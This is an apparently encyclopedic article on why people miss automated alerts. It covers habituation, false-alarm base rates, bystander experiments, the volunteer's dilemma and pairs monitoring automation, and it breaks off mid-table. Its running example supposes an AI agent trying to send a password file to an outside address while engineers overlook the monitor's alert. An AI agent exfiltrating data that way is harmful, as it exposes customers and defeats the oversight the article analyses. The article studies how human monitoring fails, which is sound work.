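# How people respond to automated alerts: habituation and diffusion of responsibility

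## What an alert asks of a person, and how the response fails

An automated alert (or alarm) is a machine's signal that a person should check something and, if necessary, act. It achieves nothing if nobody responds. Alerts come from smoke detectors, heart monitors, refinery control systems, antivirus programs and, now, software that monitors AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on their own.

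Two common explanations for a missing response are habituation and diffusion of responsibility. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people who share an alert each feel less obliged to act because the others could. A person may also ignore an alert because it is probably false and not worth the effort of checking, which can be a good decision.

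### The stages of a response

Researchers who study warnings usually break the response into stages. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), describe one such scheme, the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. A warning has to attract a person's attention and then hold it. The person then has to understand the warning, believe it and feel motivated to comply before they act. A failure at any stage can stop the whole process, as Conzola and Wogalter (2001) noted in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*.

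C-HIP has no stage at which people decide whose job it is to respond. Mayhorn and Wogalter class other people's involvement as an environmental influence, as they do lighting. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, known for their 1968 bystander experiments, included such a stage in their model of how people respond to emergencies. They proposed that a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, assume responsibility, know what to do and decide to help. Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* lists a way people can fail at each step. At the responsibility step, they fail by assuming that others will act.

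Together, the two schemes give five stages in responding to an alert. Somebody has to notice it, understand it, believe it, take responsibility for it and act on it. Suppose that at 2:40 in the morning a monitor posts a message to a channel that six engineers share, saying that an AI agent has tried to send a file of passwords to an outside address.

The engineer on duty first has to notice the message among the others, and habituation interferes with this step. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), which adapts C-HIP to computer security, places habituation here because users may come to ignore indicators they see often. If the message looks like the forty before it, the engineer may overlook it without deciding to.

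Then she has to understand the alert. It may read "egress anomaly, rule 14", and she needs to know that this means data leaving the company.

Whether a person believes an alert depends on how accurate the monitor's earlier alerts were. After false alerts, people trust new ones less and respond to them more slowly, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Ruskin and Bliss (2019), in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety*, report that the effect is more likely when workload is high, and that the mistrust can spread to similar devices.

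An engineer may believe an alert and still not act on it, because five colleagues can see the same message and she expects one of them to deal with it. This is diffusion of responsibility. In a related failure, pluralistic ignorance, people doubt that there is a problem because they take one another's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Finally, she has to act, which takes knowledge and authority. If she cannot suspend the agent herself, she has to escalate the alert to someone who can. Many systems also have an "acknowledge" button, which records that she has accepted the alert but does not stop the agent.

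Overload, meaning more alerts or other work than the time allows, can interrupt the response at any stage. An engineer may not get to the message, may read only half of it, or may start an investigation and drop it when the next alert arrives. Cranor cautions that people also skip and repeat stages. An engineer who assumes that a colleague is handling the problem, for example, may never read the message closely enough to understand it.

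### What counts as habituation

Psychologists use the word more strictly than most people who talk about getting used to a noise. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, define it as a decline in responding to a repeated stimulus, and researchers infer it only after they have ruled out changes in the senses or muscles as the cause. Thompson and Spencer compiled a list of nine characteristics in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. Shortened, the ten are:

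1. The response declines with repetition until it levels off, in many cases steeply at first.
2. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least in part (spontaneous recovery).
3. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the decline comes faster or goes deeper.
4. More frequent repetition produces a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery.
5. Weak stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline than strong ones. Very intense stimuli may produce none that anyone can observe.
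6. Repetition can go on having effects after the response has levelled off, for example by delaying recovery.
7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a new stimulus of the same kind can draw a stronger response.
8. A different stimulus in between revives the response to the original one (dishabituation).
9. That reviving effect itself wears off with repetition.
10. Some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks.

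Numbers 7 and 8 are especially useful for telling habituation apart from other explanations. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) apply them to a rat that gradually stops working for food. The rat may be full, but that is a poor explanation if it starts working again when the food changes or when something new and unrelated appears.

A response can count as habituation without showing every characteristic on the list. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, hold that only the first two, decline and recovery, are necessary, and that only some habituating systems show the others. By that standard, a single-celled pond organism and a simple electrical circuit with a diode both habituate. Habituation therefore doesn't require judging whether the stimulus deserves attention.

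A model by the psychologist Allan Wagner offers one explanation for why recovery is only partial. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues used it to simulate all ten characteristics of habituation. In the model, the mental representation of a stimulus consists of many elements. When the stimulus appears, most of the idle elements (80% in the simulations) become active. They then fade into a secondary state in which the stimulus cannot reactivate them, and only 2% of the elements in that state become idle again at each time step. If the stimulus returns too soon, it finds few idle elements to activate. With a gap of 32 steps, the second response peaks at about half the height of the first.

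A long enough pause undoes this, which accounts for the recovery. Some of the habituation lasts because the person or animal learns to associate the place with the stimulus, and the place alone then pushes some elements into the secondary state before the stimulus arrives. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the context in which it developed. On this account, an operator who comes back from a week's leave to the same desk and screen would regain only part of her old response. That is an extrapolation, since the simulations were not designed to reproduce any particular experiment.

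A reasoned decision to discount a poor alarm can look identical to habituation from outside, because in both cases the alert goes unanswered, but the two should react to different changes. A week without alerts, or a new colour and sound, should revive a habituated response. It gives no reason to reconsider to someone who discounts the alarm as unreliable, because the detector is no more accurate than before. News that the vendor has fixed the detector does give her a reason, though it has no direct effect on a habituated response. Habituation also does not depend on the alerts being false, since a nuisance alarm, one that is technically correct but calls for no action, can produce it too. Ruskin and Bliss give the example of a ventilator's alarm for stopped breathing that goes off while staff are putting in the patient's breathing tube.

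The line is arguably blurrier than this. *Habituation as optimal filtering* starts from the fact that defensive responses have drawbacks. The pond organism *Stentor* cannot feed while it contracts, so it does better to contract only when a disturbance is a real threat. If habituation is a solution to that problem, it is itself a rough weighing of benefits against drawbacks. But a memo about the detector's accuracy still cannot change it, and that is the difference that matters to anyone who has to repair a failing alert system.

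### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

It is possible to calculate how much an alert should be discounted. A detector's response has four possible outcomes. When there is a real danger, it can give an alert (a hit) or stay silent (a miss), and when there is no danger, it can give an alert (a false alarm) or stay silent (a correct rejection).

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. The scores of dangerous and harmless cases overlap, so no threshold separates the two cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also produces more false alarms. According to Ruskin and Bliss, makers of medical equipment deliberately choose sensitive default settings to avoid missing true events, and as a result most of the alarms are untrustworthy.

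How far an alert can be trusted depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs among everything the system checks. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 agent actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average, it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision (the share of alerts that are true, called positive predictive value in medicine) is about 1%.

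In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

precision = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

This monitor is reasonably good. An alert raises the odds that an action is harmful nearly a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, but about 99 in 100 alerts are still false. A perfect hit rate would barely help, because only 10 in 1,010 alerts would then be true. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

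The base rate matters just as much. The same monitor would have a precision of about 50% if there were 1,000 harmful actions a day instead of 10, and 0.1% if there were only one. So if the developers make the agent safer without changing the monitor, a larger share of the alerts will be false.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Suppose it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the hit rate to 80%. The engineers now receive 108 alerts a day, 8 of them true, which is much more manageable. But the monitor now misses two harmful actions a day, up from one every ten days.

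### When ignoring an alert makes sense

Let p be the precision, H the harm that a response averts when the alert is true, and C the cost of responding. Ignoring the alert is rational when

p × H < C

H is the harm averted, which may be far less than the harm done. H is zero if the response comes too late to change anything, however large the damage, and also zero for a nuisance alarm.

With a precision of about 1%, a response pays only if it averts harm worth about 100 times its cost. Suppose each check takes an engineer ten minutes and costs $10. Checking every alert then takes 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and costs about $10,100. To break even, each harmful action caught must avert roughly $1,020 in harm. If the usual harmful action is deleting a file that costs $500 to restore, full checking spends $10,100 to save about $4,950. The engineers should ignore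 the alerts or find a cheaper way to check them. If a one-minute glance were enough, the break-even point would drop to about $102, and the same alerts would be well worth checking.

This reasoning causes trouble when the engineer applies it to one alert after another. Each alert she ignores is about 99% likely to be harmless, but if true alerts turn up at random, the chance that all 1,010 of a day's alerts are harmless is about 1 in 20,000. She can therefore be right about nearly every alert and still let a harmful action through every day.

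That may be tolerable if each harmful action does $500 of damage. But suppose one in 10,000 does $2 million. The average harm rises to about $700, which is still below the break-even point, so ignoring the alerts is still cheaper. However, the company then loses $2 million about once every 1,000 days, and there is almost always an unread alert on file.

If the rare disaster instead costs $20 million, the average harm is about $2,500 and the engineers should check every alert, but they may not. The monitor produces about 3,600 true alerts a year, and there is roughly a 70% chance that none of them is a $20 million disaster. After a year of checking, most engineers would have seen only $500 problems and would put H at $500. The rule is sound, but the engineers estimate H from experience, and their experience usually doesn't include the rare disaster that makes checking every alert worthwhile.

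Checking an alert takes ten minutes of the engineer's time, but if she ignores it, the person harmed may be a customer whose data leaks. An engineer who considers only what she stands to lose will ignore alerts that the customer would want her to check.

### Trust in silence, and the trouble with "alert fatigue"

People can also trust a system too much. Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking. For example, an engineer might close an alert because the monitor labelled it "low severity", without looking at what the agent did. She might also notice an odd transfer herself but let it go because the monitor didn't flag it.

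Relying on the monitor's silence can be reasonable, since in the worked example only about one unflagged action in ten million is harmful. The bias is in disregarding other evidence she already has. The same person can show both this bias and the cry-wolf effect, trusting the monitor when it is silent even though she doubts its alerts.

"Alert fatigue" usually means poorer response under many alerts, and the term covers several of these failures. Ruskin and Bliss define alarm fatigue as slower or less frequent responses caused by excessive alarms. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes busy workers who become desensitised to alerts and then ignore them or respond badly. The primer also says that most warnings from drug-ordering software are inconsequential and that clinicians should usually ignore them. Ignoring them for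 that reason follows the break-even rule and has nothing to do with fatigue. Ruskin and Bliss describe the cry-wolf effect as desensitisation that may lead to mistrust, which combines habituation and disbelief.

The distinction matters because the causes need different repairs. The repairs in the table follow from the definitions and may not work in practice.

| Cause of the missing response | Stage | What should bring the response back |
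|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Noticing | A pause, or a changed look or sound |
| Cry-wolf effect | Believing | A run of true alerts |
| Reasoned discounting | Believing or acting | Higher precision, a cheaper check, or news of a larger harm |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Owning | One named person for each alert |
| Overload | Any | Fewer alerts, or more people and time |

Diffusion of responsibility is not really a form of fatigue, since it can stop a team from responding to the first alert it receives. In a log, it looks the same as the other causes of a missed response, so a hospital or company that counts only unanswered alerts cannot tell which cause it is dealing with. To find out, it would have to change one thing at a time. For example, it could assign a named owner to half of the alerts, without changing their number or appearance, and compare the responses to the two halves.

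## The smoke-filled room: responding to danger in company

The presence of other people can keep someone from responding even to the first sign of danger, before habituation sets in. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. In one, students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In the other, students in separate rooms overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure.

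### Smoke through a vent

Latané and Darley described the smoke experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, whitish smoke began to puff through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way window and stopped the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of a student first noticing it. By then the smoke was thick enough to obscure vision.

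Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) went out and reported the smoke, 12 of them within two minutes of noticing it. Another ten students each waited with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine stayed, coughing and rubbing their eyes. When three real participants waited together, somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups (38%).

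That last figure needs a fair comparison, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each member had acted as students did alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ = 98%

Someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups, a lower rate than for students who were alone. Three people acting independently would produce that figure if each had only about a 15% chance of reporting. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, but even 75% is far below the 98% expected if each member had acted independently and been as likely to report as a student alone.

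Students were also slower to notice the smoke when they were with others, perhaps because people avoid looking around in front of strangers. Those on their own typically saw it within five seconds, compared with 20 seconds for those in company. But this 15-second delay can't explain why people sat still for six minutes.

The interviews afterwards point to a different stage. Students who had reported the smoke said it seemed strange and worth mentioning, though they were unsure whether there was a fire. Those who had not reported it were also unsure what it was, but they had decided it was not a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning or smog meant to imitate a city, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to how the others reacted.

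### A seizure over an intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested people who could not watch others. They recruited 72 students at New York University for what they called a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had said he would not be listening. All the other voices were recordings.

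One of the recorded speakers mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. His microphone cut out after 125 seconds. An assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor, and the researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room, stopping after six minutes.

Among students who believed that only they could hear the man, 85% went for help before his microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of the third group did.

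The result is less bleak for the victim. If P is the chance that one listener helps and n is the number of listeners, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Darley and Latané used this formula to estimate how real groups would have done, because each of their participants was actually alone. The table shows the estimates based on the share of participants who had reported the fit by the time it ended, alongside the results of the smoke experiment.

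| Situation | Chance of a report if each person acted as people do alone | Chance of a report as found or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, one person | 75% | 75% |
| Smoke, three people together | 98% | 38% |
| Seizure, one listener | 85% | 85% |
| Seizure, two listeners | 98% | 85% |
| Seizure, five listeners | Over 99.9% | 84% |

In the seizure experiment, each person was less likely to help when others were listening, but more people could help. These effects nearly cancelled out, so by the end of the fit the victim was about as likely to have been helped with five listeners as with one. But he would have waited longer with five, since the chance that somebody had helped after 45 seconds was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. When a response has to come within a minute, that delay is as bad as no response.

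The students who failed to report seemed worried rather than indifferent. When the experimenter came in to end the session, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, torn between the fear of leaving someone to suffer and the fear of making fools of themselves or spoiling the experiment. Personality explained little of the difference in how quickly students reported. Of 16 measures of character and background, only the size of the town where a student grew up correlated with speed, and one such result in 16 could easily be chance.

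Students in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening but that it had made no difference to them, even though reporting rates fell as groups grew. The same mismatch appeared in the smoke experiment, so investigators learn very little when people who did not answer an alert say their colleagues had nothing to do with it.

### Two ways that company prevents a response

In the smoke room, a student could see that the two other people looked calm, which invites pluralistic ignorance. Each person assumes that the others know something, while the others assume the same, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. Three worried people who hide their worry can convince one another that there is no fire.

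The students on the intercom could not see one another, so they could not be misled by calm faces, but they knew that someone else could act. Darley and Latané proposed that this knowledge spreads both the duty to help and the blame for not helping among the listeners, and also lets each one suppose that help is already on its way. This diffusion of responsibility can affect even someone who is certain that the emergency is real.

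Participants' words and actions broadly fit this division. The passive students in the smoke room had persuaded themselves that the smoke was not dangerous, whereas experimenters overheard many of those on the intercom saying things like "My God, he's having a fit".

Some students in the seizure experiment still doubted the emergency. On a checklist afterwards, 20 of the 65 ticked that they had thought it must be some sort of fake, and 26 that they had not known exactly what was happening. But these answers did not differ significantly between the conditions, so doubt alone can't explain why students were less likely to report the seizure when they believed more people were listening.

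The smoke room is harder to interpret because each student could both take comfort from the others' calm and leave the reporting to them. Fear of embarrassment in front of strangers may have strengthened both effects. The seizure experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of diffusion alone, which cancelled the advantage of numbers and left a group about as likely to respond as one person. Groups in the smoke room were much less likely to respond than one person, which suggests that seeing the others' calm reduced reporting further. The comparison is loose, since the experiments differed in other ways, including who was in danger.

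Pluralistic ignorance and diffusion of responsibility need different remedies. A clearer signal should help against pluralistic ignorance, and so should asking people for their opinions separately, before they can see one another's reactions. Neither does much about diffusion of responsibility, because someone who is sure that something is wrong can still assume that a colleague will deal with it.

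Expertise among the listeners made little difference in one version of the seizure experiment, in which the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who had worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five participants still went for help, about as quickly as in comparable groups. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but Darley and Latané offered the sensible explanation that treating a seizure takes skill, while anybody can report one. The same may hold for escalating an alert, which takes much less expertise than fixing its cause.

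### The volunteer's dilemma

Diffusion of responsibility can occur without weakness of character. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, used a simple game to show that it can arise even among people who understand their situation perfectly. N people face a problem that any one of them can solve. Whoever acts loses c. If nobody acts, everyone loses b, which is larger than c. Each person must choose without knowing what the others will do.

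A person alone should always act, since c is less than b. When others are present, it is better to do nothing if somebody else will act, and to act if nobody else will.

Suppose that each person stays passive with probability q. Acting costs c for certain. Staying passive costs b, but only if all N − 1 others stay passive too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options cost the same on average:

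c = b × q^(N−1)

Solving this gives the mixed equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing their own odds:

- each person stays passive with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1));
- nobody acts with probability qᴺ = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of what is at stake, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
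|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

Failure becomes more likely as the group grows, because each new member gives the others a further reason to hold back. The chance of failure levels off at c/b, here 10%, and most of the increase occurs by the time the group reaches five people.

This extends the break-even rule for alerts, where c is the cost of checking and b is the precision multiplied by the harm averted. In a team of ten sensible people, an alert worth ten times the cost of checking can therefore go unanswered 7.7% of the time, and one worth only twice the cost can go unanswered 46% of the time.

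In the mixed equilibrium, each person loses exactly c on average, the same as if they had acted, so being in a group doesn't help them. A group of ten loses ten times c on average, though it would have lost only c if just one person had acted. Diekmann calls the payoffs of this strategy very low.

The game has better equilibria, in which one particular person acts, everyone else relies on that, and nobody has a reason to change course. But there are N of these equilibria, one for each person, and people who can't communicate have no way to settle on the same one. With a duty rota, everyone knows who is meant to act, so naming an owner should help even when everybody is already well informed and well meaning.

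*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) analysed a version of the problem in which people volunteer anonymously and only one of the volunteers has to act. Even without duplicated effort, the chance that nobody comes forward rises with the size of the group. A larger group may be more likely to succeed if people share the work and each additional helper makes it much easier for all of them.

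The game fits the results of the 1968 seizure experiment better than those of the smoke experiment. In the seizure experiment, 62% of people acted when there were two listeners, which implies a c/b of about 0.38. With five listeners, the formula then predicts that 21% will act, but Darley and Latané found 31%. That condition had only 13 participants, so the gap could be due to chance, but laboratory versions of the game also show that people hold back more in larger groups, though less than the equilibrium predicts.

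For the smoke groups, a failure rate of 62% would need c/b to be about 0.73. That would make a short walk down a corridor nearly three-quarters as bad as whatever the students thought would happen if nobody reported the smoke. This ratio would be unremarkable if they had decided the smoke was steam, but strange if they believed the building was on fire. The game assumes that everyone agrees on b, but the students in the smoke room were misjudging it.

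### How general the effect is

Neither experiment was large, but many others followed. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from the 1960s to 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). If half of people would help when alone, an effect of that size means that roughly 36% would help in company.

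That is a real reduction, though much smaller than the one in the smoke room, and it isn't enough on its own to make a victim worse off with two witnesses than with one. If two people each have a 36% chance of helping and act independently, the victim has a 59% chance of getting help, compared with 50% from a single person. Two people would do worse than one only if each person's chance fell below 29%. The average therefore supports the claim that individuals hold back when others are present, but gives little support to the popular belief that a victim is better off with one witness than with several.

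Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. They attribute this to people recognising such emergencies faster and more clearly, which leaves less room for doubt and creates more pressure to act. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The most striking figure from the smoke experiment, one report from ten people, came from the condition with actors. Unlike those actors, colleagues in an office or a control room sometimes react, and one person's reaction can prompt everyone else to react.

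In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, the presence of a second bystander hardly affected whether people helped once the danger was obvious, even though helping had become riskier. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants had the chance to help a woman when a man began to get violent. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

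In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, with an average of 3.8 people intervening out of about 16 present. The odds that somebody would intervene rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander. The likelihood of intervention did not differ significantly between the three places, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

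The footage is compatible with the bystander effect, because a larger crowd can contain more helpers even if each member is less likely to help. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether each person was less likely to help in company than alone. They cite Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, which found this pattern among bystanders who were separated but knew of one another. The footage does challenge the story that made the subject famous, that 38 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping. Later historical work also disputes that account.

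The 90.9% figure relies on a generous definition of intervention, which included calming gestures and comforting the victim. In a check of 85 clips, however, the researchers found only one where comforting was all that anyone did. Other sources give lower rates. Observers in bars saw bystanders calm things down in 26% to 40% of assaults, and two studies of police files found rates of 11% and 74%. Philpot and colleagues think such records miss much of what happens in a confused fight, which is plausible, but their own clips came mostly from nightlife districts and lacked sound.

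The footage is only mildly reassuring about automated alerts. A fight is loud and easy to recognise, and the people around it can see whether anyone has stepped in. An alert in a shared channel may be one cryptic line read at separate desks by several people who can't tell whether a colleague is already handling it. These conditions are closer to those in which the experiments found company most harmful. They recur wherever two people monitor one machine or several teams receive the same alert.

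### What an audible alarm changes

If people are slow to respond partly because the danger is ambiguous, a loud alarm should remove that ambiguity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, used the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to explain why people might be slow to react to advanced AI. He argued that the main function of a fire alarm is not to provide evidence of a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence, and he could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to be for a real fire.

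On his account, the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on, so a person can leave without looking foolish. In the smoke room, each of the three students might have been privately worried but unwilling to be the first to show it. A bell would have made it acceptable for all of them to leave.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that embarrassment fully explains the smoke experiment, or that alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment. The students may have treated one another's calm as evidence that they were safe. An alarm could also help by adding evidence of danger or by giving people an excuse to leave. Groups often act on uncertain dangers without any single moment that makes the danger common knowledge.

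How people behave in buildings gives Grace some support. In the early stages of house fires, people often hear odd noises, misinterpret them and talk them over with whoever is there, and an alarm bell doesn't always stop this. Guylène Proulx, who studied evacuations at Canada's National Research Council, listed the usual reasons in *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000) and did not include shyness in front of others. People may not hear the alarm, recognise the sound or know what to do, or they may have lost confidence in the alarm after too many nuisance alarms.

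Proulx and Jonathan Sime had earlier run five evacuation drills at an underground station in Newcastle upon Tyne, reported in *To Prevent "Panic" in an Underground Emergency* (1991). The station took nearly 15 minutes to clear when the only signal was a bell, and less than six when staff used the loudspeakers to tell passengers what was happening and where to go. Each drill tested a different arrangement once, on different passengers, so the exact times are unreliable, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

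The bell in Newcastle did create common knowledge that a bell was ringing, because every passenger could hear it and could tell that the others heard it too. If most bells people have heard were tests or faults, a bell alone is not enough to give them shared knowledge of a fire, and seeing a platform full of people standing still makes them even less likely to believe there is one. The announcements told passengers what the bell meant and what to do. Yudkowsky's account may still describe what happens once people believe an alarm, but it explains less about how they come to believe it.

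Another limit of common knowledge is that people who have it may still leave it to others to act. In the seizure experiment, students in the larger groups knew that the others could hear the man and that the others knew the same of them, but they were less likely to go for help than students who thought they were alone. Diekmann's game also assumes common knowledge, and people in it still leave the work to one another.

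When a fire alarm sounds, everyone has to leave the building themselves, but only one person needs to call the fire brigade. Everyone in an office can therefore hear the bell, believe it and walk out promptly, each assuming that somebody else has made the call.

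## Two people monitoring one automated system

Employers often give two people the same check so that one can catch what the other misses. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, for example, and two pilots watch the same autopilot. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two work independently, and sharing a task can make them less independent.

### What a second checker should add

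Suppose that each person misses a share m of faults and that either of them can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

m × m = m²

If two people each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, the pair misses only 4%. But people may make less effort on a task they share, which psychologists call social loafing. If sharing the task raises each person's miss rate to about 45%, the pair misses about 20% of faults (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one person working alone.

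In general, the gain disappears when each person's miss rate rises to √m.

| Miss rate of one person alone | Miss rate of an independent pair | Individual miss rate at which the pair is no better than one person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10% |

The better people are at the task, the less loafing it takes to cancel the gain from working in pairs. If two people would each find 80% of faults alone, each could find nearly a third fewer before the pair lost its advantage over one person working alone. If each would find 99% alone, a drop of about 9% is enough.

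Adding more people can make monitoring less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. In this calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

Two people can also miss the same faults when neither is loafing. Suppose that 80% of faults are easy and each person misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each person misses 80% of those. Each person misses 20% of all faults, but the pair still misses 13%, because both tend to miss the same hard ones. Trying harder may not help much, but a second person with different skills or instruments might.

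### Pilots and co-pilots

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the experiment, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

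On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If each person misses 1.85 events in six, two people working independently would be expected to both miss only about 0.6.

The experiment can't show why the pairs did so badly, because the researchers did not measure how often anyone looked at the gauges. Co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they may have been too busy to monitor well. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who spotted a problem had to get the pilot to act.

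Teaching students about automation bias beforehand had more effect than adding a second person. Students who had this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. But it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, and telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly affect either kind of error.

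### Counting the checks

Psychologists in Berlin measured effort directly, using a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could verify the report by clicking to open two readings, and the software logged every click. They had two other tasks to do at the same time, so checking took time away from those.

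According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, people in an early version of this experiment by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) checked less when they believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system. The experiment could not show whether pairs were safer than individuals, because people working alone already checked so much that pairs had little room to improve on them.

In an experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 participants monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners checked an average of 125 different reports, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

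These figures are close to the break-even point in the calculation above. People alone skipped 22% of the checks, so a pair would lose its advantage if each member skipped 47%, and members skipped 41%. If partners had skipped checks independently at that rate, 17% of reports would have gone unchecked, but the real pairs left 13%. Partners therefore did not tend to skip the same reports, and lower effort explains the whole shortfall. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest real advantage for pairs.

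The gap between the groups widened over the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less. The automation never failed during that time, so the experiment measured checking but not whether people caught faults.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two partners together found no more failures than one person working alone. For example, if one person working alone finds 80% of failures, a 25% drop leaves 60%. Two people who each independently find 60% would together find 84%, only four percentage points more than the one person working alone.

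### When the partner is a machine

Someone who works alone with an automated aid is already sharing the task in a sense. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 80 students fly the simulator alone, half of them with the aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The more strongly students agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility, the more errors they made (correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions). Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

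Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, used a robot arm as the partner. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Only a small square around the mouse pointer was sharp, so the software could record which parts of a board each student had examined. One group worked alone, and the other received pictures on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects. The researchers had scripted these marks.

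The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but left five unmarked in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of these five, missing 34%, while students working alone found an average of 4.23, missing 15%.

Yet the two groups seemed to search equally hard. Both uncovered around 90% of each picture, took about the same time, and reported high effort and a sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

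They compare this with a finding in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Some participants opened the information that would have exposed an error, but missed the error and could not say what the information had been. Similarly, in a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

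Looking less and looking without attending therefore leave different traces:

| Measure | Looking less | Looking without attending |
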